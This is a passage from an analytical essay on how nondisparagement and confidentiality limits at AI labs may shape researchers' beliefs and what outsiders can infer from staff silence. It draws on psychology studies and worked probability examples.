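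Earlier experiments had found large differences, but often with only about 20 people in each group. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (1967) reported that a small payment changed attitudes more than a large one only when people could still refuse after hearing the offer. If so, a recruit who signs a nondisparagement clause without reading it has little to justify, because they never knowingly chose silence. The 2024 result casts doubt on whether freedom to refuse matters that much.

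The replication doesn't settle the question for AI labs. The students who had no explicit choice still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9, and someone who stands to lose $2 million would probably feel less free than that. The students also had to think up arguments and may have persuaded themselves by doing so, whereas a silent researcher doesn't have to argue for anything. One response to the replication, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, draws on studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing from outside psychology. The pressure in those studies is more realistic, but they too involve doing something unpleasant rather than keeping quiet.

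The theory predicts that a lab researcher's beliefs will change most if they could have spoken without serious consequences, think they should have, and didn't. This fits a researcher who drops a critical paragraph after one mild sign of disapproval better than it fits someone bound by OpenAI's old exit agreement.

### When the softened draft becomes the memory

Most researchers publish something, but they leave out or soften the parts a reviewer wouldn't like. They may later remember the softened version better than what they found. In 1978 the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked people to read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous, then describe him to someone who either liked or disliked him. People wrote kinder descriptions for a listener who liked him. Their later recall of the original text was skewed in the same direction as their descriptions, even after two weeks.

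Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, note that several later studies found the same thing, and set out to learn why. In their first experiment, 65 students in Cologne read about a man called Michael, who could seem either adventurous or reckless. They then described him, without using his name, to a student called Armin, who would supposedly try to identify him. The experimenter casually mentioned that Armin liked Michael, or that he didn't. Ten minutes after finishing, the students heard whether Armin had guessed correctly, and then tried to recall the original text word for word.

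Two people who didn't know which group each student was in rated the recalled texts from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive).

| What students heard about Armin's guess | Average recall if Armin liked Michael | Average recall if Armin disliked him | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was right | +0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| It was wrong | +0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Armin's opinion affected what the students wrote in both groups, but it affected their memories only when the description seemed to have worked. Writing a slanted description therefore changed the students' memories only if they also felt that they and Armin saw Michael the same way. In a second experiment, the effect on memory appeared only when the listener belonged to the writer's own group. This difference depended on how much the writers trusted the listener's judgement of people.

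A lab researcher might find that a model was tested for six days, which could be called "hurried" or "efficient", much as Michael could be called "reckless" or "adventurous". If the researcher writes "efficient" in a draft for a respected colleague, who approves it, and the paper is then published, the conditions are close to those in the half of the experiment where the effect appeared. A lawyer who demands the same word is more like an outsider, and the researcher may clearly remember that the lawyer chose it.

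There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect at an AI lab. The students had no opinion of Michael before they heard Armin's, whereas a researcher has often spent months on the tests before anyone reviews the paper. The researcher can also look up the data. But the data only show that testing took six days, and the researcher's memory of whether six days seemed reckless at the time could still change a lot.

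The effect also requires people to produce a message. Higgins and Rholes found that it disappeared when people expected to write a description but never did. Someone who says nothing about the tests because a contract forbids it has no softened version to remember.

### Forgetting what the story leaves out

A researcher who often talks about a project but always leaves out the same thing may find that thing harder to recall. The usual explanation is that related memories compete, so remembering one requires suppressing the others, which makes them harder to recall later.

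Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, pairs of people studied a list that linked categories to examples, such as "fruit" to "orange". One member of each pair then practised recalling some examples from some of the categories. On the final test, these speakers remembered the practised examples best. They remembered the examples they had skipped from the same categories less well than examples from categories they had not practised at all. For example, practising "orange" made "apple" harder to recall but did not affect "broccoli".

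In the third experiment, which was more like ordinary life, forty people read a long story about a boy's day and retold it in pairs, choosing for themselves what to include. Afterwards they were worse at recalling events they had left out of an episode they discussed than events from episodes they had never mentioned. For speakers, this was a large difference, about one standard deviation. It was only about a third as large in the second experiment, where the experimenters chose what speakers practised. Listeners showed the same kind of forgetting, so what a researcher leaves out could also affect what colleagues remember.

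Message discipline at a lab may therefore cause more forgetting than a blanket ban. A researcher who gives twenty interviews about safety tests from a page of talking points should forget more than one who is barred from discussing the tests at all, because the interviews involve repeatedly recalling the number of tests and the good scores while skipping the fact that managers cut the schedule.

In studies so far, personal and emotional memories have not fully resisted the effect. Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012), in *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, found it in four experiments on people's memories of their own lives, among both strangers and couples and for both emotional and unemotional events. Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009), in *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation*, extended it to memories of the September 11 attacks, which most people had gone over many times. However,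 Stone and colleagues point out that the September 11 study measured how quickly people recognised a memory. It showed that unmentioned memories took longer to recognise, not that people had lost them.

The effect also has limits that matter for an expert. Cuc and colleagues discuss an earlier study of word lists that found no forgetting when people had linked the items to one another while learning them. They suspect that a story whose events are closely connected might be protected in the same way. A researcher may know that the schedule was cut, which test was dropped as a result, and which fault that test would have caught. Because the researcher has linked these facts, recalling one may bring back the rest. Abel and Bäuml (2015) also cite work in which selective recall sometimes helped memory.

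Private thought also affects what a silent person remembers. In *Toward a Science of Silence*, Stone, Coman and colleagues (2012) classify silences partly by whether the person privately recalls what they don't mention. A researcher who thinks "but they cut the schedule" whenever the talking points come up is rehearsing that fact, even without saying it aloud. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Complex Relationship between Memory and Silence*, Stone doubts the common belief that memories fade merely because people don't talk about them.

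People can also forget a fact without changing the opinion they based on it. They often remember that they disapproved of something long after they have forgotten why. But a researcher who can't remember the reasons will find it harder to defend the opinion when a colleague questions it.

### Losing the people who would disagree

Public argument exposes mistakes. OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted a claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems where people who knew better could see it, and so he found out he was wrong. If he had kept the claim to himself, he might have gone on believing it.

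Expecting an argument can improve a person's thinking. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked students for their thoughts on controversial issues, after telling some of them that they would have to justify their views to another person. Of the students who expected to do this, those who didn't know the other person's opinions considered more sides of the issue, while those who did know tended to move towards those opinions. A researcher who writes for the public has to prepare for readers with a wide range of opinions, whereas one who writes mainly to get past a review committee knows what the committee wants.

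Actual discussion can help a great deal. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a well-known logic puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, against 75% of the groups. The groups were not just lucky enough to include someone who already knew the answer. If each of six members had a separate 9% chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one would do so is:

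1 − 0.91^6 ≈ 43%

Arguing about the puzzle evidently helped people who would have failed alone. But a logic puzzle, unlike the question "was six days enough?", has an answer that everyone recognises once somebody explains it. Arguments about safety may therefore be much better at correcting mistakes of fact than mistakes of judgement.

Silence of this kind preserves whatever mistakes people already have, rather than pushing them towards the lab's view. A researcher who wrongly thinks the tests were fine will go on thinking so. So will one who wrongly thinks they were a disaster, and that researcher may hold the belief more strongly for never having heard a good reply. Even a lab that cares only about its reputation should care about this, because a worried employee who has never tested the worry in an argument may eventually resign over a misunderstanding.

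### When a forbidden thought grows stronger

People don't like being told what they may not say. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm called the urge to recover a threatened freedom "reactance", and argued that it makes the forbidden option more attractive. In a 1973 experiment by Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold, students who learned that a censor had stopped them from hearing a speech moved towards the speech's position.

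A researcher who receives a contract forbidding all criticism might react similarly and wonder what the lab has to hide. This suspicion is partly emotional and partly a reasonable inference, since a company with nothing to fear has less need of the clause. The inference is weaker if the researcher knows that lawyers put the same clause in every contract.

The evidence for reactance fits silenced speakers only loosely. Worchel and Arnold studied people who could not hear something, whereas a silenced researcher already knows the criticism and can't say it. The preschool experiment is closer in one way, because the children knew the toy but could not play with it. A severe threat made the toy no more attractive to them than simply taking it away did. Perhaps four-year-olds are more used to obeying than adults are, but the result is a reason not to assume that harsh bans regularly backfire.

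Keeping a secret can also make people think about it more. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to avoid thinking of a white bear for five minutes. The students kept thinking of it anyway, and once allowed to think of it, they did so more often than students who had been allowed to from the start. Real secrets seem to have a related effect. In ten studies published in 2017, Michael Slepian and two colleagues found that people caught their minds wandering to their secrets far more often than they had to hide them. Those whose minds wandered to their secrets more often reported lower well-being.

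These results are relevant to OpenAI's old exit agreement, which required people to keep its terms secret for life. A former employee who thought about the agreement every time someone mentioned OpenAI would have been unlikely to forget the criticism it prevented. But the studies of real secrets can't show that secrecy caused the thinking, because people probably think most about secrets that matter to them anyway. A person who keeps thinking about a belief may also become surer of it without checking whether it is true.

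### Harsh clauses and friendly reviewers

If the theory of insufficient deterrence is right, a clause that threatens millions of dollars should change what people say but not what they believe. Friendly review and soft norms should silence fewer people but change more people's beliefs.

Suppose 100 researchers at a lab think the tests were rushed. A harsh clause silences 95 of them. At a similar lab with only friendly reviewers, 40 out of 100 keep quiet. Borrow the rates from the preschool experiment, in which the mild threat lowered the toy's appeal for 8 children out of 22, or 36%, and the severe threat did so for none:

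95 × 0% = 0 researchers change their minds under the harsh clause

40 × 36% ≈ 14 change their minds under friendly review

At the first lab, all 100 people still think the tests were rushed, but only five say so. At the second, 86 think so and 60 say so. The first lab, the harsh one, looks far more united from outside, even though more people there disagree with it.

Now suppose that pressure makes no difference, as Vaidis and colleagues found for essays, and that 10% of the people who stay silent at both labs change their minds. Then about ten change their minds at the harsh lab and four at the friendly one, and the ranking reverses. The contrast between harsh and mild limits therefore depends on the part of the theory that did worst in its largest test. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having adults keep quiet about something they believe under either a heavy or a light threat.

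The other mechanisms provide some separate support for the contrast.

| Effect of silence | Under a harsh clause | Under friendly review and soft norms | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying one's own silence | Little change | Opinion moves towards the lab's | The largest replication found that freedom to refuse made no difference |
| Remembering the softened version | None if the person writes nothing | Memory moves towards what a trusted reviewer liked | Students describing a stranger |
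| Forgetting what was left out | Little if the person avoids the whole subject | Details fade if the person keeps telling a partial story | Measures memory, not opinion |
| Losing correction | Mistakes last longer, in both directions | The same, on subjects that people learn to avoid | Tested on puzzles with a right answer |
| Reactance | The forbidden view may become more attractive | Little | Mostly tested on audiences, not speakers |
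| Preoccupation | More frequent thoughts about the criticism | Little | May reflect how much the secret matters |

A friendly reviewer, such as a trusted colleague, is the kind of audience whose opinion affected what the students in Cologne remembered. An explicit order, such as a harsh clause, seems to work differently. Echterhoff and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Alexander Todorov in which some participants were prominently told to match their description of a person to the listener's opinion. Their impressions of the person stayed unbiased, presumably because they knew why they had written what they did, but their memories of the original text were still biased. An openly imposed message may therefore leave a researcher's judgement intact for a while but still distort their memory of the facts behind it.

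Friendly review could also change minds for a simpler reason than dissonance, which is that a respected colleague's objection is evidence. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that the tests were rushed, or odds of 4 to 1. A colleague advises cutting the claim, and the researcher thinks this advice is twice as likely if the claim is wrong as if it is right. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so the researcher should now be about 67% sure. A clause that appears in everyone's contract is equally likely whether or not the tests were rushed, so it should leave the researcher at 80%.

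On this account, some of the change that friendly review causes is good, because colleagues are often right. But when a colleague is really passing on the company's wish to avoid embarrassment, the researcher mistakes the advice for an expert's opinion of the tests. A lawyer's objection is easier to discount because everyone knows that a lawyer's job is to protect the company.

Whether a threat is harsh or mild also depends on what people notice and believe. Former OpenAI employees who never noticed their nondisparagement clause could hardly have used it as an excuse. If former Google employees with older London contracts believe the company's assurance that it won't enforce the clause against them, the threat becomes mild, and anyone who still keeps quiet has a poorer excuse than before. The theory then predicts that the assurance would free some people to speak and make the rest more likely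 to change their minds. The prediction is rather fragile, but it shows that one can't tell from the contract alone how a limit affects belief.

### Do these results apply to AI researchers?

The most obvious difference between researchers and preschool children is that a four-year-old may have no settled opinion of a steam shovel. An adult who has spent a career on software testing has many reasons for thinking that six days is too short, and would have to revise many of them to feel comfortable staying silent. Adults are also better at finding excuses that don't require them to change their opinion. A researcher can think "I have a family to support" or "nobody would have listened", and both may be true.

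This objection is strong against the toy experiment and weaker against the other experiments. The participants in the studies by Szekeres and colleagues were adults who presumably already had attitudes to minorities. Still, staying silent for a few minutes in front of a stranger is very different from staying silent for years about one's own work. The effect might build up with repetition, or people might get used to keeping quiet and stop feeling a need to justify it. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show which happens.

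Many researchers joined a lab because they were worried about AI, but the strength of that worry may not stop their own silence from changing their beliefs. In the theory, caring more makes silence less comfortable. If the weight of the worry rises from 10 to 40 and the excuse stays at 10, the formula gives 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, up from 0.5. In their fourth study, Szekeres and colleagues found the effect only among people who had already valued speaking up. So researchers who think it's their job to warn the public may be under more strain than those who don't, who have little to justify.

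However, people who care more about an issue are also more likely to speak up and less likely to give up their opinion. A researcher who cares but stays silent may change a different belief instead. According to PsyPost, people who failed to object also changed their views about whether action had been necessary and how far they were responsible. A researcher at an AI lab might still think the tests were rushed but decide that a public warning would achieve nothing, or that they can do more good by staying and keeping their influence. These judgements may be sound, but someone who needed an excuse for staying silent could reach them too, and the researcher may not be able to tell which is the case. A survey with only the question "Were the tests adequate?" would miss this change.

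A third objection is that limits on public speech still allow private argument. Researchers can complain at lunch, write internal memos and argue with their managers, which should weaken several of the effects. Someone who has told the head of safety that the tests were rushed has not really been silent, and so has less to justify. Retelling the whole story to a friend helps keep the awkward parts in memory. Private critics can also correct mistakes, and may do it better than outsiders because they have seen the data.

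Suppose that a researcher's argument contains a mistake, and that each of ten informed outsiders who reads it has a separate 15% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

If only two colleagues hear the argument, and each has a 50% chance of noticing because they know the project, the figure is:

1 − 0.5^2 = 75%

In this calculation, two good colleagues are nearly as useful as ten outsiders, provided the colleagues think independently. If they trained in the same team and share a blind spot, the second adds little, and the chance could be as low as 50%. Outsiders are valuable partly because they have different blind spots.

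Private argument also has a risk that public argument mostly lacks. People adjust what they say for trusted, like-minded listeners, such as a researcher's colleagues, and then remember the adjusted version. If most of those colleagues think the tests were fine, a researcher who criticizes the tests gently at lunch every week could come to remember the criticism as a minor quibble. Complete silence would not have that effect. Private talk therefore protects a belief best when at least one listener is willing to hear the blunt version.

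Not everyone has such a listener, and even Beth Barnes trusted only a few people with honest criticism of labs. Former employees often have more trouble finding one than current employees do, because confidentiality prevents them from discussing the details with new colleagues, and old colleagues may be wary of them. Someone who left OpenAI under the old agreement had a very good excuse for public silence, so they should have had little need to change their opinion to justify it. But they also had fewer people to check that opinion with.

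## How silence changes what colleagues and outsiders believe

When nobody at a lab reports a serious problem, outsiders tend to assume there isn't one. This is often sensible, because if ten people knew about a botched safety test and could discuss it freely, one of them probably would. But outsiders will be too confident if they think staff are freer to speak than they are.

### What an outsider can infer from silence

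Let *p* be an outsider's initial estimate of the chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem. Let *n* be the number of employees who would know about the problem, and *s* the chance that each of them would speak up. Assume for now that they decide independently, and that nobody raises an alarm if there is no problem. If everyone stays silent, the chance of a hidden problem is:

*p*(1 − *s*)^*n* ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)]

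Suppose *p* is 20% and ten people at a lab would know about a problem. Among 1,000 such labs, 200 have a problem. If staff are free to speak, and each of the ten has a 30% chance of doing so, someone speaks up at about 194 of the 200. That leaves 806 silent labs, of which six, or about 0.7%, have a problem.

Now suppose a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%. Nobody speaks at 163 of the 200 labs with a problem, so 163 of the 963 silent labs have one. That is about 17%, so silence hardly changes the initial estimate of 20%.

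An outsider who doesn't know about the gag will estimate 0.7% when the correct figure is 17%. The secrecy clause in OpenAI's old exit agreement could cause this mistake because it hid the ban on criticism. If a lab admits to a gag, outsiders learn nothing more about its tests, but they learn not to take its silence as reassurance. Anthropic's promise to let people disclose any nondisparagement clause is therefore useful even if those people never criticise anything.

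The 30% figure may be too high, because staff without a nondisparagement clause still face the other pressures that Beth Barnes described. If those pressures alone limit each person's chance of speaking to 5%, there is still a 13% chance of a problem at a lab without a clause when its staff stay silent. Removing the clause would then make silence only slightly more informative.

The number of people who know also matters. If 100 gagged employees would know about a problem, their silence lowers the chance that it exists to about 3%. Outsiders can be fairly confident that a silent lab has no scandal that the whole company knows about, but they should be much less sure that it has no bad result that only one small team has seen.

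In June 2024, Platformer remarked that the argument for AI safety had begun to feel tedious, because the harms from language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". Anyone could check this for harms that users and journalists can see. Problems inside a lab are harder to see from outside, so a lack of alarming news about them is less reassuring when staff are less free to speak.

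### When insiders influence one another

The assumption that no one raises a false alarm doesn't matter much. If each of the ten employees who are free to speak had a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of a problem when all ten stay silent would be 1.2% instead of 0.7%. The assumption that people decide independently matters far more, since ten people on a project usually have the same manager and talk to one another.

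| Who would know about the problem | Chance of speaking | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 free people who decide independently | 30% each | 0.7% |
| 10 free people in two teams, each of which decides together | 30% per team | 11% |
| 10 free people who all follow one colleague | 30% for the whole group | 15% |
| 10 gagged people who decide independently | 2% each | 17% |

If ten people are free to speak but all follow one colleague's lead, outsiders learn almost as little from their silence as they would if all ten were gagged. People at the labs do seem to follow one another. Neel Nanda disclosed his agreement with Anthropic only after Oliver Habryka had raised the subject, and several former OpenAI employees described their exit terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper had reported on the company's agreements. Outsiders may therefore hear either several warnings or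 none, and hear none more often than the first row implies.

People in a large group can also feel less responsible for reporting a problem, because each expects somebody else to do it. If 100 people would know about a problem but each has only a 3% chance of reporting it, their silence leaves a 1.2% chance that the problem exists, which is slightly less reassuring than the silence of ten people who each feel responsible.

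Influence can work in the other direction too. Someone who would never speak alone may sign a letter that twelve colleagues have already signed.

### The list of former OpenAI staff

Soon after Piper's reports in May 2024, some LessWrong users tried to work out who might still be unable to criticise OpenAI. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, they estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement. They found only five who had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. Seven people had reported that the terms did not apply to them.

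The compilers worried most about former staff who now evaluated AI models or worked on AI policy. Those they named included Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The compilers asked anyone who was free to speak to say so.

Some internet companies publish "warrant canaries", statements on their websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company can't mention it, but it can delete the statement, and alert readers will notice. The version borrowed for LessWrong works a little differently, because people who confirm that they are free to speak make everyone else's silence more conspicuous.

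When employees confirm that their company has released them from a nondisparagement agreement, outsiders learn something even if the employees have no criticism to make. Suppose five of the ten gagged employees in the earlier example announce their release. Each now has a 30% chance of reporting a problem if one exists. If they still report nothing, the chance of a hidden problem falls from 17% to about 4%.

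The list also showed how easily outsiders can misread silence. The compilers later removed four people they had named as possible signatories in sensitive jobs. Three said they had never signed, and OpenAI had released the fourth, Barnes, from the agreement.

Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under the agreement, thought the compilers had exaggerated the danger. He argued that the clause made little difference to officials and evaluators, who already avoid attacking companies in public so that they don't look partisan. He also thought the compilers had misread the contract's ban on "interfering" with OpenAI's business relationships. They took it to cover almost anything that might make the company less valuable, but he took it to mean stealing those relationships. Hilton disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and he called its use of the agreements "highly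 inappropriate".

He may well be right that the clause changed few people's conduct, but outsiders still can't tell an official who never criticises OpenAI in order to stay neutral from one who has promised not to. Another commenter made this point about an imaginary evaluator called Alice, arguing that even if she could truthfully swear that the agreement had never influenced her work, "reasonable third parties would be unwise to believe her".

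One commenter suggested that evidence of harm would be a case where a person in a position of trust had to judge OpenAI, said something bland, and later turned out to have known something bad. The nondisparagement clause, not ordinary confidentiality, would also have to be the reason the person kept quiet. This is a fair standard for accusing someone of a breach of trust, but outsiders could rarely meet it because the missing fact would have to come out first.

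Hilton and Piper both thought that OpenAI had released most people from their nondisparagement agreements. The five public announcements are weak evidence either way, because we would expect about five if OpenAI had released all 500 people and 1% of them announced it, or if it had released 50 and 10% of them did. Hilton gave several reasons why people might not announce their release, including remaining legal doubts and a wish to stay out of a public controversy.

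Piper had better evidence, since OpenAI had released all of her half-dozen or so earlier contacts. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, chosen at random, the chance of this would have been:

0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

The reporter's contacts were not a random sample, but if OpenAI had been choosing whom to release, it would probably not have favoured people who talked to her. She also expected anyone OpenAI had left out to contact her anonymously, and nobody had. This is another inference from silence, but a fairly good one, because former staff could reach her in confidence.

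### Letting staff annotate a lab's promises

In a 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano suggested making silence more informative through "underlined statements", a scheme in which staff anonymously add public caveats to a lab's formal statements. Barnes later endorsed the scheme.

The main advantage of anonymous caveats is that their absence would be evidence that a statement is true. Suppose a lab underlines the sentence "we completed every test in our safety framework", ten people would know if this were false, and outsiders initially see a 20% chance that the lab is hiding a problem. If anonymity raises each person's independent chance of objecting from 2% to 30%, seeing no caveats would lower that 20% to 0.7%. An honest lab also benefits, because outsiders have more reason to believe it.

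False caveats could spoil the scheme. If 200 employees can comment and each has a 0.5% chance of adding a baseless objection, the chance that at least one appears is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Readers would soon learn to ignore objections. If the lab displayed nothing until three people had objected, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 8%, but a real problem that ten people knew about would go unmarked 38% of the time.

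Outsiders would also have to trust whoever runs the system. If the lab deletes caveats, or if staff suspect that it can trace who wrote them, none will appear beside the statement, whether or not it is accurate. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, describes a similar problem at an imaginary company that invites staff to post about its safety work every month, "warts and all", but quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. Readers wrongly believe that the employees are speaking freely.

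Saunders also proposes that staff take confidential concerns to an independent organisation. The organisation could announce that it had received several concerns and that the lab was not behaving responsibly on some issue, without giving details. Readers would have to trust the organisation, but they would at least know that the silence was misleading.

No lab seems to have adopted Christiano's scheme, though a commenter recommended it when Evan Hubinger asked LessWrong readers, in *evhub's Shortform*, what Anthropic should do differently. The commenter also suggested polling all employees every quarter on when they expected AGI and on related questions, and publishing the results. A poll has an advantage over waiting for volunteers because a low response rate is visible. It would be much less useful for exposing a particular bad test, unless somebody already knew to ask about it.

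### Misjudging what colleagues think

Employees also draw conclusions from silence, especially about one another's opinions. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately disagree with something but each believes that the others accept it. If several researchers are worried about a launch but none of them objects in a meeting, each may conclude that everyone else is satisfied.

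In the best-known study, published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students about drinking on campus. In the first part, 132 students rated their own comfort with it at about 5.3 on an 11-point scale and estimated the average student's at about 7.0. If the sample was representative, the students overestimated the average by more than a point and a half.

Prentice and Miller also followed about 50 students over a term. The men's comfort with drinking moved towards what they had wrongly believed was normal, while the women's did not. The sample was small, and students may be more eager to fit in than experienced researchers. Still, the result suggests that a false belief about colleagues' opinions can partly come true. The last section's experiments showed how people might change their minds to justify their own silence, but here other people's silence seems to have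 been enough to change the men's views.

A petition can correct an employee's underestimate of how many colleagues share a concern. Before July 2026, a worried employee at OpenAI may have thought that only a handful of colleagues agreed that the world needed tools for slowing AI down. After the petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the employee could see that 394 colleagues had signed it.

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the "spiral of silence" theory in the 1970s. It holds that people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their opinion then seems rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet.

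In *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited*, Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found a small correlation, 0.10, between seeing support for one's political opinion and expressing it. If half the participants in a study felt supported and half spoke overall, about 55% of those who felt supported would have spoken, compared with 45% of the rest. The effect was no weaker online. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. Under the same assumptions, the percentages would be roughly 67% and 33%.

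A researcher talking to teammates about their own project is arguably closer to the second case, although none of the three groups is made up of colleagues. Suppose 50 members of a team are worried about a launch and 50 are not, and the worried members wrongly think they are a small minority. If the larger effect applies, about 17 worried people and 33 unworried people will say what they think. A newcomer who counts the opinions they hear will conclude that two-thirds of the team is unworried, when the team is evenly split.

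A correlation cannot show that feeling outnumbered caused the silence. People who speak up may find allies by doing so, and shy people may underestimate their support. The correlation also tests only the first step of the spiral. Researchers would have to follow the same group over time to see whether silence then leads to more silence.

### Facts that only one person knows

Even employees who are willing to give their opinions may fail to share what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member of a group has part of the information and the parts are misleading on their own. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with two job candidates and three judges. The same structure works for three researchers who must decide whether to launch a model:

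| | Reasons to launch | Reasons to delay |
|---|---|---|
| All three researchers know | 3 | 0 |
| Only the first knows | 0 | 2 |
| Only the second knows | 0 | 2 |
| Only the third knows | 0 | 2 |
| Each researcher's own total | 3 | 2 |
| The group's total | 3 | 6 |

Each researcher knows three reasons to launch and two to delay, so if the reasons are equally important, each thinks the lab should launch. Together they know six reasons to delay and only three to launch, but if they vote without discussing their reasons, they will vote unanimously to launch.

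Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information in a way that hid the best candidate's strengths, 18% did. One weakness of the study is that "best" was partly a matter of taste, since as many as 33% of the participants preferred someone else.

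Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed most of this doubt in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a rating and paying people for choosing the right candidate. Groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues covered 65 studies of such tasks. It found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members had different information than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. Larger groups talked longer and discussed more of what everyone already knew, but not necessarily more of what only one person knew.

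Stasser and Titus explained part of the failure by simple chance. If each researcher has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact, a fact that all three know comes up with a probability of:

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

A fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears roughly two of the three reasons to launch and two of the six reasons to delay, so the case looks evenly balanced. If people become more reluctant to mention bad news, and the chance that each reason to delay comes up falls to 10%, the group still hears roughly two reasons to launch but, on average, fewer than one to delay.

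Hidden-profile experiments are artificial, because the experimenters choose the facts so that a group can only reach the right answer through discussion. In real projects, people may have more facts in common. But AI labs deliberately divide information between teams to protect their secrets, so they probably create some hidden profiles by accident. A team that sees only its own worrying result may treat it as an exception when three other teams have similar ones.

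### Can open discussion inside a lab make up for public silence?

Labs have a good argument for keeping meetings confidential, but not for banning criticism based on public facts. A lab could argue that it needs frank discussion among its staff more than it needs public critics, because employees know the project and may speak more bluntly when they don't expect to be quoted in a newspaper.

Frank discussion would help with pluralistic ignorance, since people can't stay wrong about colleagues' opinions for long if everyone states them. It is less certain to solve hidden profiles. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each person part of the information, then a record of a discussion in which the group had exchanged all of it. Even then, people rarely found the right answer, apparently because they gave more weight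 to facts that supported their first impression. *Process gains in group decision making* attributes more of the failure to groups exchanging too little information of any kind. A lab could have both problems, and a longer meeting would fix only the lack of exchange.

How a lab frames a question may affect what it learns. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case identified the culprit more often than groups that believed they could only make a judgement. A lab might therefore learn more by asking "which of the promised tests did we skip?" than by asking "are we comfortable with this launch?"

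A lab could also appoint someone to argue against each release. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The paper recommends the technique only for teams that are used to criticism. By this advice, labs whose staff are afraid to disagree should be the most careful about using the technique, even though they need it most.

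Outsiders benefit from internal discussion only if the lab acts on it. Suppose that discussion leads a lab to find and fix 80% of its serious problems, so that *p* falls from 20% to 4%. If all ten insiders then stay quiet under a gag, the chance of a remaining problem is about 3%, instead of 17%. If all ten were free to speak and stayed quiet, the chance would be 0.7%, even with *p* at the original 20%. Internal discussion and freedom to speak also work well together, because free staff can warn the public about problems that managers heard about and decided not to fix.

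But an outsider usually can't tell a lab that fixes 80% of its problems from one that fixes none, because both are silent and both may say they encourage open debate. The outsider's estimate has to lie between 3% and 17%, depending on how much they trust the lab.

Researchers at other labs are outsiders too. If one lab discovers that a popular safety test misses a dangerous ability, its own staff can stop relying on the test after one meeting, but rivals who use it will go on trusting it until somebody tells them.

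## Field evidence on speech limits and belief

Nobody seems to have measured whether limits on speech change what AI researchers believe. Economists, medical researchers and a trade union have studied similar limits in other workplaces, but they mostly recorded what people said or what the rules allowed, which can differ a lot from what people believe.

### What workers wrote after the law changed

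In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. If those contracts had been holding back complaints, reviews should have become more negative once the laws took effect.

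The three states passed other measures against harassment at about the same time as the new laws, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Sockin and colleagues therefore checked whether ratings fell more in industries where confidentiality agreements were common, such as finance (70% of workers), than in industries where they were less common, such as construction (41%). They then subtracted any similar difference in states without a new law. The main analysis covered about 3.65 million reviews.

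They estimated that the laws lowered ratings by 0.27 stars for an industry in which every worker had an agreement. On average about 60% of workers did, so the typical fall was:

0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16 stars

This is 4.7% of the average rating, roughly equivalent to one reviewer in six taking off a star. Reviewers also wrote 7.8% more about the disadvantages of their workplace and no more about its advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%, from about 1.9% of reviews to 2.3%. The study has since appeared in a journal with slightly larger estimates, which the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives as a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

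Most of the change came from people who had never written a review before, which suggests that silent workers started to speak rather than that earlier reviewers changed their minds. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, as one would expect if they were less afraid. But these results measure only speech, and there is no record of what the new reviewers thought while they were silent. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect to news coverage of these agreements, and that coverage may have lowered some workers' opinion of their employer as well as making them bolder.

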